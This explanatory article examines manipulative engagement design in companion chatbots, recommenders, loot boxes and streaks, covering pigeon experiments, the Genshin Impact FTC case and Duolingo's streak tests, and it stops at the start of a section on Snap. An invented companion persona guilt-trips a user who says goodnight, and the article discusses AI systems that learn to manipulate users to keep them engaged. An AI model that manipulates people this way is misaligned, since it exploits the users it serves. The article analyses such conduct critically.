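# Tests for manipulative engagement design in AI chatbots and recommender systems

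## How engagement features work and what a test for manipulation must settle

Engagement is the measured use of a product, such as the minutes people spend in an app, the messages they send and the days they return. Companies that run social feeds, games and chatbots usually earn more when engagement rises. Many practise engagement optimisation, which means choosing a design, ranking or model because it raises engagement. Many of the resulting features simply make a product more appealing. Critics argue that others keep people using a product by bypassing their judgement, and legislators, regulators and courts now have to decide which ones do. The dispute centres on recommender systems and companion chatbots. A recommender system is software that selects and orders existing content for each user, as a video feed does. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, to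 sustain a personal relationship over many conversations.

Nightjar is an invented companion app. Its user, Ruth, spends most evenings chatting with Otis, a persona with apparent feelings. At 8:40 p.m. her phone warns her that her streak of 46 consecutive days using the app will reset at midnight. She opens the app and chats. After her eleventh message she receives a gift, a drawing of her dog in a raincoat. The night before, a gift came after three messages, and the night before that, after forty. At 9:30 she types that she is going to bed. Otis replies, "You're leaving already?" and adds that there is something he has been meaning to tell her. She puts the phone down at 10:10.

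The question about leaving comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which studied how real apps respond when users say goodbye. A test must settle which of Nightjar's features, if any, manipulate Ruth. All of them have harmless counterparts in ordinary life. Piano teachers keep practice charts, friends turn up with presents, and hosts press their guests to stay for one more drink. The answer depends partly on how such features affect behaviour, and psychologists learned much about that from experiments on pigeons.

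### What unpredictable rewards do

*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) reported experiments in which animals, mostly pigeons, pecked a key for grain. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which pecks bring food. The rule can be based on the number of pecks (a ratio schedule) or on time (an interval schedule), and the required number or wait can stay fixed or vary unpredictably around an average.

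| Schedule | What brings the reward | Typical behaviour | A likeness in an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every hundredth response, say | Fast runs, with a pause after each reward | A badge for every 100 messages |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that changes each time | Fast, with fewer long pauses | A gift after an unpredictable number of messages |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set wait | A slow start that speeds up as the wait runs out | A bonus that unlocks every 24 hours |
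| Variable interval | The first response after a wait that changes each time | A steady, moderate rate | Checking for a message that may come at any moment |

Ruth's gifts follow a variable-ratio schedule. Her streak fits none of the four rows well, because it adds the threat of losing something she already has.

Making rewards unpredictable can change behavior even when the average number of responses per reward stays the same. Ferster and Skinner moved a bird from a variable-ratio schedule, which gave food after an average of 360 pecks, to a fixed-ratio schedule, which gave food after every 360 pecks. By the third session the bird paused after most rewards, and it pecked only 250 times in that session's last 70 minutes. The long pauses went away when they restored the variable schedule.

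But on a ratio schedule, a bird that pecks faster also eats more often, and the extra food might explain the extra pecking. To separate the two, Ferster and Skinner wired two boxes together. The first bird was on a variable-ratio schedule. Each time it earned food, the second bird's next peck also produced food, however few pecks the second bird had made, so both birds received food equally often. By the fourth session, the first bird was pecking two to three times a second and the second slightly less than once. The result did not repeat with another pair, in which the bird on the variable ratio at first almost stopped pecking, but later experiments with more pairs did find the difference. Animals can therefore respond at very different rates for equally frequent rewards, so response rate is a poor measure of how much reward they get.

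These records don't support the popular belief that a habit built on a variable ratio is the hardest to break. When Ferster and Skinner stopped the food after variable-ratio training, the birds pecked thousands more times and then stopped fairly quickly. A bird trained on a variable interval pecked 18,000 times at a slowly falling rate. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) reports Skinner's most striking figure, 73,000 pecks in four and a half hours without food, from a bird trained on a fixed ratio of 900. The same article calls the variable ratio "the heart of all gambling devices and systems", and prize draws in video games work on a similar principle. But unlike the pigeons, which were hungry and could not leave the box, Ruth has had dinner and can switch off her phone.

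One possible explanation from neuroscience for why surprise matters is the reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons fire more when a reward exceeds the prediction, do not respond when it matches, and fire less when it falls short. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports the same pattern in rats, with 13 of 44 neurons responding significantly to unexpected rewards and 7 to missing ones. A gift that Ruth cannot predict should keep producing such errors, but that is an inference from laboratory animals to people with phones.

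### How a company picks its features

Nightjar's designers need not have read any of this, because a company can find the features that keep people using a product by A/B testing. It randomly assigns users to two versions, runs both for a few weeks and compares average daily use. Suppose 50,000 users get a version in which Otis accepts a goodbye, and they average 31 minutes a day, while another 50,000 get the version with the plea and average 34. With random assignment and groups this large, the plea very probably caused the difference. The company keeps the plea, tests a new wording against it, and repeats this for as long as average use rises.

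This is a good method for finding out whether the plea raised average use, but it doesn't show why. Ruth may have stayed because she was enjoying herself, because she felt guilty, or because she wanted to hear the secret, and the log would record the same forty minutes in each case. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewell messages prolonged use through anger and curiosity, and enjoyment did not account for the effect. An average can also rise because a few people stay for hours while everyone else leaves as before. Some of those few may be using the product compulsively, which means continuing despite their own intention to stop or cut down (whether any compulsive use amounts to a clinical addiction is a separate dispute).

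Recommender systems raise the same problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a system that steers people into a long video series because the time they have already spent on it will keep them watching. They suggest that Facebook, for example, could ask users how much time they would want to spend there next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. A wide gap between those answers and the logs of time spent would be better evidence about free choice than the logs alone. Carroll and colleagues concede that some of the answers would conflict with the platforms' interests.

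They also suggest that such a process could produce manipulation nobody planned. A company may train its system only on short-term measures, but each time it retrains and adjusts the system based on the results, it may push the system towards whatever keeps people using it for months.

The usual vocabulary does not fit that possibility well. A dark pattern is an interface that is designed to impair the user's choice or that substantially has that effect. The standard examples, such as subscriptions that take one click to start and a dozen to cancel, are mostly deliberate. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the state's statutory definition. That definition depends on whether an interface has the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", so it can cover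 a feature whose designers had no bad motive. It does not distinguish impairing a choice from merely influencing it, and doing so requires an account of manipulation.

### Two accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert in this sense when its target is not conscious of it and could not easily become so by trying. Ruth's streak is not covert, since the counter is in plain sight and she knows what it is for. The gifts are harder to judge, because she sees every gift but not the rule that times them. Similarly, she can read the plea but cannot see the test that selected its wording.

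The best objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden comes from Klenk (2021), who argues in *(Online) manipulation* that people often manipulate one another openly. In one of his cases, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip even though the guilt trip is obvious. In another, a woman who works in online marketing keeps seeing baby advertisements as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has done exactly the same thing. A government could then aim to abolish manipulation by educating its victims, without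 doing anything about the manipulators.

A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that a person who sees the pressure and gives in has either been coerced by a threat she could not resist or acted on a bad reason, which is her own business. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a persona that begs in plain words is not manipulative, unless the company's undisclosed testing counts as the hidden part. That is a serious weakness in an account meant to cover companion apps, and Klenk's argument is stronger.

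Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reason the person has for doing it. An A/B test that a company judges only by minutes of use fits this description almost perfectly, but so does much else. Klenk accepts that parents who steer small children without explaining themselves are manipulating them, often permissibly, so a legislature could not simply ban careless influence. It would also have to establish when the carelessness is wrong.

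Carroll and colleagues take a technical approach. They ask when an AI system itself manipulates, even if its designers never meant it to, and sort possible definitions by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. A causal diagram can show this with arrows running from the system's actions to its reward. If a path from action to reward passes through a user's mood, the system has an incentive to change that mood. An incentive alone proves little about whether a system manipulates people. A system may never act on the incentive because it lacks the data or training, and a system without the incentive could still manipulate someone by chance.

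Requiring intent is meant to close that gap. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intentional when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, a definition that makes no claim about machine minds. One promising test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep influencing the user. If Ruth starts ignoring guilt, for example, the replies might switch to teasing her curiosity. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough. A definition without intent would also cover accidents, such as a harmful tactic that a system tries once while exploring. As a legal workaround, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that a court could impute intention to a chatbot from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's own intention or the chatbot's foreseeable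 effects, much as negligence law considers foreseeable harm.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, a view that Klenk's cases challenge. They also note that it is unclear what people must be unaware of. Ruth might not know how the system chooses a reply, how the company trained it, or, in other products, that a system is operating at all. Asking her whether she was aware is unreliable, because the question itself may prompt her to say yes. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, therefore keep covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warn against tying the two closely together.

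Finally, harm means that the person would have been better off had the system not acted as it did, which depends on the alternative used for comparison. For a feed, the alternative might be random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's product or no product at all, and each choice involves a value judgement. If Ruth is lonely, she may be better off with Nightjar than in an empty flat, but may not be better off than she would be with a version of Otis that says goodnight. The second comparison seems fairer for judging the plea, since the plea is the feature in dispute.

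The most serious objection to the scheme as a whole is that it doesn't settle whether something counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues leave open which criteria a definition needs and how much of each. Researchers can work without those answers, but a judge needs them to decide a case.

### Five questions for a legal test

Any legal test for manipulative design has to answer five questions, whether or not its drafters put them into words.

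1. Whom does the rule protect? It may cover everyone, or only children, or people with a weakness the company knows about. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have reacted. Carroll and colleagues relay an argument by the legal scholar Willis that this standard breaks down once companies target a specific individual at a specific point in the day, and that a company may be unable to recover what it showed to whom. Replies that a model writes for Ruth alone raise the same difficulty.

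2. What must the designer have intended or known? The answer can run from a proven purpose, through knowledge and negligence, to nothing at all. As the California bill stood in July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a chatbot's output was "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences for the primary purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Under that wording a prosecutor who can show the effect has no need to prove the purpose. A/B tests matter here as well: a company that has tested the plea knows what it does to average use.

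3. Must the influence be hidden? If so, a notice explaining how Nightjar times its gifts might be a complete defence, and an open plea might need no defence. If not, the rule needs some other way to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

4. What effect on choice must someone prove? More minutes are easy to prove and show little. Ruth's goodbye is better evidence, because she stated an intention and then acted against it within seconds. Nothing comparable exists for the streak, which worked on her before she had opened the app. A rule can also ask only what a feature is likely to do to people in general, and spare the claimant from proving what it did to her.

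5. What harm must follow? For Susser and colleagues the deeper harm is the damage to a person's autonomy, over and above any money lost, and California's definition of a dark pattern likewise mentions no further injury. Other rules require financial loss, or physical or psychological injury. The time over which a court counts the harm matters too, since *Manipulation and the AI Act* points to losses that build up slowly, such as years of mindless scrolling, and no single evening of Ruth's would show them.

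## Loot boxes: random draws from a fixed list of items

A loot box is a prize draw in a video game that the player pays for before learning what is inside. Its prizes are fixed-item rewards, meaning the designer lists the items in advance and sets the odds of each. Many games also guarantee a rare item after a set number of failed draws. Because the list and the odds exist before anyone plays, an outsider can work out what a prize is likely to cost. Nobody can do the same for a chatbot's reply, because the chatbot composes it on the spot.

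### What a rare prize costs

Suppose an invented game, Lanternfall, sells draws at $2.50 each, with a 0.6% chance of a rare hero per draw. A hero takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.006, or about 167, draws, which cost $417, and many players do much worse. The chance of getting no hero in 100 draws is 0.994 to the power of 100, or about 55%, so more than half of the players who spend $250 get none. A player who multiplied 0.6% by 100 would think she had a 60% chance of success, when she has about 45%.

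If the designers guarantee a hero on the 90th draw, the average falls to (1 − 0.994⁹⁰) ÷ 0.006, or about 70 draws, which cost $174. But 59% of players will fail 89 times and pay $225 for all 90 draws.

The guarantee protects players from the worst runs of luck, but it also gives those in the middle of a bad run a sound reason to keep paying. After 60 failed draws, a player needs about 28 more on average to get a hero, compared with 70 for a newcomer, and if she stops she may waste the 60 she has paid for. Without the guarantee, she would be no nearer to a hero than the newcomer.

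### Belgium, the Netherlands and the gambling test

Gambling laws commonly apply when a player stakes something, chance decides the result, and the player can win a prize of value. A paid loot box plainly meets the first two conditions. Most of the argument has been about the third, although the leading Dutch case was decided on a different issue.

*Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018) examined four games for the Belgian Gaming Commission. Belgian law's test for gambling has four elements: a game, a wager, the possibility of winning or losing, and an element of chance. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Belgian Gaming Commission recommends criminal prosecution over illegal loot boxes*, the commission found that FIFA 18, Overwatch and Counter-Strike: Global Offensive broke the law, and it suggested prosecuting their publishers. The commission interpreted winning broadly, since Overwatch's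 boxes held costumes and other decorations that players could not sell to each other.

The Netherlands Gaming Authority read Dutch law more narrowly. Its *Study into loot boxes* (2018) looked at whether prizes had a monetary value. According to the law firm CMS, it found four of the ten loot boxes it studied unlawful because players could trade the prizes outside the game, which gave them a market price. The regulator then ordered Electronic Arts, the publisher of FIFA, to change its player packs or pay a penalty. These packs contain random footballers for the game's Ultimate Team mode.

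In 2020, the District Court of The Hague sided with the Dutch regulator. AKD's *Loot boxes are legal in the Netherlands* (2022) explains that the court treated the packs as a separate game because players could open them apart from the football matches. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned that decision in March 2022. It held that the packs were an "inseparable part" of a game of skill, according to Otto's *Dutch Gambling Authority vs Electronic Arts, and the future of loot boxes*. Mein-MMO's *FIFA 22* reports two further reasons: players earned most packs by playing, and they could sell their winnings only on a black market, usually by selling a whole account.

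The Belgian regulator therefore considered FIFA's packs unlicensed gambling, while in the Netherlands they were lawful. The difference had nothing to do with their odds, their price or their effect on players. The subtitle of a peer-reviewed critique, *Paid Video Game Loot Boxes Are Not Gambling Under Dutch Gambling Regulation?*, accuses the Council of State of "shifting the goalpost". That seems fair, because if legality depends on the surrounding game, a publisher can sell the same draw lawfully by building enough other gameplay around it.

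The broad reading has had problems too, because a finding that loot boxes are illegal still has to be enforced. PCI Registered Reports' *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* describes a field study that found loot boxes still widely on sale there. In the Netherlands, representatives of six parties responded to the ruling with a motion for stricter rules and a possible ban, according to Clifford Chance's *The ultimate loot drop* (2022).

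One advantage of the gambling test is that a regulator does not have to show that the publisher meant any harm, hid anything or injured anyone. But the test does not apply to a draw that falls outside the definition of gambling, no matter how misleading the advertising or how young the buyer. American regulators started with those two problems.

### The Genshin Impact case

Genshin Impact is a free game in which players assemble a team of heroes, and it has grossed more than $4 billion from in-game sales. In January 2025 the US government sued its publisher, Cognosphere, which trades as HoYoverse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had referred the case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2025) calls it the first action by the United States against loot boxes.

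The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes how players pay for a draw. They buy Genesis Crystals with dollars, exchange the crystals for Primogems, and exchange those for a token that they use to draw. Each draw costs 160 crystals, or $2 to $3. The smallest bundle has 60 crystals, so a player who buys only that bundle needs three of them for one draw and has 20 crystals left over.

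Banners in the game advertised a featured "5-star" hero for about three weeks at a time, with a countdown clock and phrases such as "Probability increased!" The base chance of drawing any 5-star hero was 0.6%, and the chance of drawing the featured one was 0.3%. The game guaranteed a 5-star hero within 90 draws, but half the time it was not the featured one. The player might then need up to 90 more draws to get the featured hero, for a total of 180 draws costing $360 to $540.

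The government's 0.3% is right for an early draw, but it leaves out the guarantee of a 5-star hero by the 90th draw. Genshin Impact published a combined rate of 1.6%, or one 5-star hero per 62.5 draws. (A flat 0.6% with that guarantee would give one per 70, so the odds must rise before the 90th draw.) The first 5-star hero is the wrong one half the time, so getting the featured hero takes about 94 draws on average, a long-run rate slightly above 1%. Those draws still cost well over $200.

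#### Deception

The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a policy statement. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, though the FTC need not show that it misled anyone. Second, the FTC judges it from the position of a consumer acting reasonably or, if the company targets a particular group such as children, a reasonable member of that group. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses. Information about cost is ordinarily material.

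Genshin Impact's advertised "boost" meant only that the featured hero was available during the promotion. One menu listed the hero's "Percentage of 5-Star Item Drops" as 50%. A reader could easily mistake this for the chance of winning the hero in a single draw. More accurate figures were in further menus, but under the 1983 statement, fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

The government also described a promotional video by a popular YouTuber, whom HoYoverse had paid more than $100,000 for two short videos. She appeared to open twelve boxes in a row and win the featured hero, but the game allows at most ten at a time, and the animation before her win was the wrong colour for a 5-star prize. The video had more than ten million views.

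All five commissioners supported the charge that the company misrepresented the odds, but they split over a second deception charge, about cost. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that converting the currencies took no more arithmetic than comparing jars of peanut butter, and that the charge "infantilizes the American consumer beyond recognition". He is right about the price of a draw, which a player can calculate with one division. But to estimate the price of a hero, a player has to combine a low probability with a guarantee and a 50% chance that the guaranteed hero is the wrong one, and few adults could do that in a shop menu.

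#### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The government alleged that both the layered currencies and the sale of loot boxes to children and teenagers were unfair. The statute's test for unfairness has three elements, and at least one side had difficulty with each.

| Element of unfairness | The government's allegation | Ferguson's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury | Some children and teenagers spent hundreds or thousands of dollars | The FTC had not assembled strong evidence of injury |
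| Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury | Young players act more impulsively, and nobody warned families when they downloaded the game | Parents can withhold a credit card or switch on parental controls |
| Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it | Many successful games sell no loot boxes, and the publisher could have shown plain prices and checked ages | The FTC had not shown that such benefits were absent |

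Ferguson's point about parents is the strongest of his three, because nobody can run up a large bill without a means of payment. It is weaker when a parent approves one purchase in a free cartoon game without knowing that the game will keep charging the card for draws. It also barely applies to teenagers with their own money.

The U.S. Department of Justice devoted only one paragraph to why chance appeals to children, and it invoked "variable ratio reinforcement", the reward schedule from the pigeon experiments, without citing a study. Ferguson objected that no FTC precedent made marketing illegal for being too enticing, but he left open a future case against "virtual slot machines" for children if the FTC brought the evidence. He became the agency's chair within days (Feuer, 2025, *A Kids’ Privacy Adventure*), which gave extra weight to his view of what such a case needs.

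Slaughter cited a precedent that Ferguson did not discuss. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC finding against manufacturers who sold children penny sweets, a few of which had a penny inside the wrapper. The Court accepted that this gambling device exploited buyers who could not protect themselves. The facts closely resemble a loot box, but the ruling applies less directly as law because it concerned unfair competition against rival sweet makers and came decades before the three-part test.

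#### The settlement

Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million without admitting the allegations. The money was a civil penalty, and the government had sought civil penalties only for violations of the children's privacy rule, because the game had collected data from under-13s without parental consent. The loot boxes brought no fine of their own. They did bring changes to the game, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation for Entry of Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) sets out:

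- Players under 16 may not spend real money in the game without a parent's consent, and the parent must first see the odds and the range of possible total costs.
- Players must be able to buy a draw directly with money, at a stated price.
- The odds of a featured item must appear next to it, along with the range of what it could cost in dollars.

The unfairness charges covered teenagers up to age 17, but the consent rule applies only through age 15. Adults get clearer information, but the draw is otherwise the same for them.

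### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Ferguson asked for evidence of injury, but most of the research addresses the narrower question of whether people with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. It has found that they do. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, a 2018 survey of 7,422 players, found that a player's category of gambling problem accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot-box spending (η² = 0.054). *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* repeated the survey with 1,172 people and found a similar effect (η² = 0.051). Problem gamblers in that sample had spent an average of $38.24 on loot boxes in the past month, compared with $11.14 for people without a gambling problem.

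These effects are modest, though the near-identical results are unlikely to be a fluke. However, the second sample included 207 problem gamblers (18%), a far higher share than in any ordinary population, so its averages are weak evidence about players in general.

The figure for teenagers is larger. *Adolescents and loot boxes*, a survey of 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, found an η² of 0.120. Those who had paid for loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high on a measure of problem gambling as those who had not. The paper calls the η² "an order of magnitude larger" than the one for the link between problem gambling and alcohol dependence, but it gives that figure as 0.06, so the loot box figure is only twice as large.

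None of these surveys shows whether loot box spending or problem gambling came first. Loot boxes might teach people to enjoy gambling, people who already gamble too much might be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people might overspend on both. The distinction matters for the law. If loot boxes create gambling problems, the harm is serious and could affect many people. If they mainly attract people who already have such problems, fewer people are at risk, but publishers earn a disproportionate share of their money from the customers who find it hardest to stop.

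The closest thing to an experiment was the removal of loot boxes from the game Heroes of the Storm. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared players' spending before and after. Average spending fell from $83.86 to $48.46 among problem gamblers and stayed at $8.47 among people without a gambling problem. This fits the second explanation, but the study included only 15 problem gamblers. The drop had a p-value of 0.029, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four groups, and spending by moderate-risk gamblers appeared to rise. The result is suggestive but too weak for a regulator to rest a case on.

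### Publishing the odds, or banning the sale

Disclosing the odds is the usual remedy, and it addresses the charge of deception well, but it is doubtful that it changes what people spend. China has required games to publish their odds since 2017. *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 2022) reports a survey of players there in which most loot-box buyers had seen the odds, but only about a fifth of those said they spent less as a result. Self-reports without a comparison group are weak evidence, and a trial that showed the odds to only some players would be much better. Still, the result is unsurprising, because an accurate figure of "0.6%" leaves the buyer to work out the 55% chance of getting nothing for $250.

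In 2022 the United Kingdom decided not to extend its gambling law to loot boxes and turned to industry-run protections instead. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on loot boxes in games that minors can use.

Brazil has gone furthest, banning loot boxes in games aimed at children and adolescents or likely to attract them. The ban is part of Law 15.211 of 2025, a statute on children online that took effect in March 2026. It covers random virtual items that players pay for without knowing the contents, so courts don't have to decide whether a costume has a market price or whether a pack belongs to a game of skill. Disclosing accurate odds is not a defence. The hard question is which games are likely to attract minors, and publishers with an adult audience can still sell the same draws.

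## Streaks on Snapchat, Duolingo and companion apps

Brazil's ban on random items doesn't cover streaks, because nothing about a streak is random. Ruth knows that opening Nightjar before midnight will take her streak from 46 to 47, and that she will lose the streak if she doesn't. Variable rewards keep people responding because the next response might bring a reward, whereas a streak keeps them returning because one missed day would erase a record that took weeks to build.

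As a streak gets longer, users lose more by breaking it, and each new day adds proportionally less. Going from two days to three makes a streak 50% longer, but going from 200 to 201 adds only 0.5%, and anyone who misses a day at that point needs 200 days to get back. Duolingo, a language-learning app known for its streak, uses the same arithmetic on its blog. The company says that once the novelty wears off, it relies on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It also concedes that learners who lose a streak keep everything they have learned. They lose only the day count, whereas a loot-box player who gives up after 60 failed draws may forfeit progress she paid for.

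### The counter, the warning and the repair

Duolingo has published more than most companies about how each part of a streak affects use. These results are self-reported, lack sample sizes and margins of error, and cover only a small selection of the company's experiments. Jackson Shuttleworth, who leads Duolingo's retention team, said on Lenny's Podcast (*Behind the product*, 2024) that the company had run more than 600 streak experiments in four years and dropped about half of the changes.

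An app with streaks has to define what counts as a day's activity. Duolingo's users originally set a daily target in points, so a person could finish several lessons and still lose the streak. According to Shuttleworth, changing the requirement to one lesson a day brought a large rise in daily users, but reducing it further to a single exercise made no difference. Duolingo also reports that a livelier animation for extending a streak made new learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app a week later.

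One of the biggest gains came from a single line of text explaining that a missed day resets the count. Shuttleworth recalled that it added over 10,000 daily users. Explaining how the streak worked made it more effective, which is a problem for using disclosure to prevent manipulation.

Duolingo's first big success with streaks was a late-night notification warning users who were about to lose theirs, according to *How Duolingo reignited user growth* by Mazal, a former head of product. Staff could reword and retime notifications freely but needed a strong justification and the chief executive's approval to send more of them. This limit was set for commercial reasons, because Groupon, a discount company, had sent so many emails that customers stopped responding.

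Duolingo's "Streak Freeze" preserves a streak through a missed day if the user has equipped it in advance. A refill costs 400 gems, the app's currency. When Duolingo let people hold two freezes at once, the number of daily learners rose by 0.38%, perhaps because people whose streaks survive a missed day still have a streak to lose. According to *Lenny Distilled*, an outside collection of quotations from the podcast, Shuttleworth recommends more flexibility for beginners and less for people on long streaks, which would give the least flexibility to the users with the most to lose.

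Shuttleworth also said that retention climbs steeply over the first seven days of a streak and then levels off, which he attributed to loss aversion. But most people who were going to quit have done so by day seven, and that alone could produce the same curve. Mazal acknowledges this problem with a similar finding for ten-day streaks, and it also applies to Duolingo's claim that learners who reach seven days are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course.

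Even so, the company put a figure of this kind on screen. Shuttleworth recalled that it told new users a 30-day streak made them seven times more likely to finish, and he called the result a "huge win". A learner could easily think this meant that the streak itself would make her more likely to finish. The FTC's test for deception therefore fits this message better than it fits the counter, which isn't misleading.

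### Experiments on intact and broken streaks

Testing whether a streak count itself changes behaviour requires varying the count while holding the behaviour fixed. Silverman and Barasch (2022) did this in *On or Off Track*, a series of seven studies with more than 4,000 participants. Their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, describes one study in which everyone did three strength exercises and logged them in an app. Everyone then did a fourth, but the researchers told some participants that the app had not logged it. When choosing what to do next, 66.23% of those with an intact streak picked another strength exercise, compared with 57.86% of those with a broken one. All of them knew they had done four in a row, so the gap of about eight percentage points came from the app's record.

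Another study used questions in Portuguese and Hawaiian. Participants with an intact Portuguese streak were more likely to continue when the app displayed it, while those with a broken streak were less likely to continue when the app displayed the break. The difference between intact and broken streaks grew when people blamed themselves for the break and shrank when they could repair it.

Almost half of participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or restore a streak. This may be the most useful result for a legal test, because watching an advertisement does not help anyone learn a language.

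Apart from data from a university fitness programme, these studies used simulated apps. They show that a log affects behaviour, but a streak of four exercises is a poor guide to how strongly a 46-day streak motivates Ruth. They also don't isolate loss aversion. Silverman and Barasch argue that keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself, which could be true even if people felt losses and gains equally. A more direct test would replace the streak with a running total of days that never resets for half of an app's users. If they came back as often as the other half, the threat of loss would have little effect.

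*Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in real life. The researchers randomly assigned 60,000 Peruvian pupils in grades four to six to receive different messages, or no messages, about an optional maths app over six weeks of their summer holiday. In the group that received no messages, 5.3% of pupils used the app at least once, and these pupils used it in 31.7% of the weeks. The table gives the other groups' increases over these figures in percentage points.

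| Messages | Pupils who used the app at least once | Share of weeks used, among those pupils |
|---|---|---|
| About the pupil's streak | +2.8 | +9.4 |
| Personal reminders and praise | +3.8 | +6.9 |
| A generic reminder | +1.4 | +2.5 |

The first two rows can be compared fairly because both groups received two messages a week, while the third group received one. Personal reminders brought more pupils to the app, but those who came used it for longer if they received streak messages, and total use was about the same. The last column compares only pupils who chose to use the app, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Aulagnon and colleagues found no sign that a broken streak discouraged pupils from returning, although the laboratory results suggest it would. Their messages encouraged pupils to start again, and their streaks were counted weekly, which made them easier to keep.

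Pupils in the streak group scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher on a maths test at the end than those who got no messages. But only 1,503 of the 60,000 took the test, and the streak group did not do significantly better than the groups that got ordinary reminders. The trial is decent evidence that streaks sustain use, but its evidence that they improve maths scores more than ordinary reminders do is weak.

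### Help with a goal or pressure to return

The best argument for streaks is that they serve as commitment devices, which people use to make it harder for themselves to back out later. Someone who wants to learn Spanish knows that some days she will not feel like practising, and she may be glad of a counter that makes her more reluctant to skip. The argument suits language learning well because one day's progress is too small to notice. Barasch told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that streaks are a "win-win" because people who log their behaviour are usually pushing themselves to accomplish something, and the company earns money when they return.

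Some of Duolingo's tests support this view. Use rose when learners could choose a target length for their streak, and also when they could decline to set one. A version that preselected a harder target did significantly worse. People apparently stick better to commitments they make themselves.

However, learners were declining only the target. Their answer changed nothing after that screen, and the streak counter had started with their first lesson whether they wanted it or not. Duolingo kept the option to decline because it brought more people back, so keeping it doesn't show whether the company respects users' choices.

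Better evidence would measure progress toward the user's goal separately from app use. A company could hide the streak counter from a random half of its learners and test everyone's Spanish six months later. If the half with a counter opened the app more often but spoke no better, the streak would be serving the company's goal rather than the learners'. The company could also check what people do after a late-night warning. Completing a full lesson suggests that the learner needed a reminder, while rushing through the easiest lesson again suggests that they wanted to protect the streak. It could also offer people on long streaks a switch that permanently hides the counter, and report how many use it.

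Aulagnon and colleagues report that Khan Academy, an educational website, retired a streak feature because losing a streak for reasons outside their control could demotivate pupils. The site now promotes streaks again, and its *Keeping your streak alive* mentions a rule many students follow, that one practice problem a day is enough.

The defence is much weaker for a companion app, because users often have no goal apart from using it; Ruth, for example, is not studying for anything. Shuttleworth made a similar point about games, saying that 3,000 days of playing one might not feel the same as 3,000 days of learning Spanish.

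Real companion apps seem to use features similar to streaks more often than streaks themselves. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) evaluates five popular apps and describes no streak counter in any of them. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, and Linky shows this reward on the screen that sells subscriptions. The same three apps assign a level to the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". HiWaifu and Nomi have neither feature, but all five apps nudge people to return regularly, for example by sending notifications or having a character express worry about their absence.

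Users lose less by missing a day with these features than they do with a streak. A user who skips a day of Replika misses that day's coins but keeps those already earned. A relationship level makes it harder to leave the app altogether, because a user who moves to another app has to start over with a new companion.

### The state lawsuits against Snap

A Snapstreak, on the messaging app Snapchat, counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other a photo or video. If either forgets, both lose the streak, so a teenager who wants an evening off also has to let down a friend, whereas a Duolingo learner who skips a day loses only her own streak.

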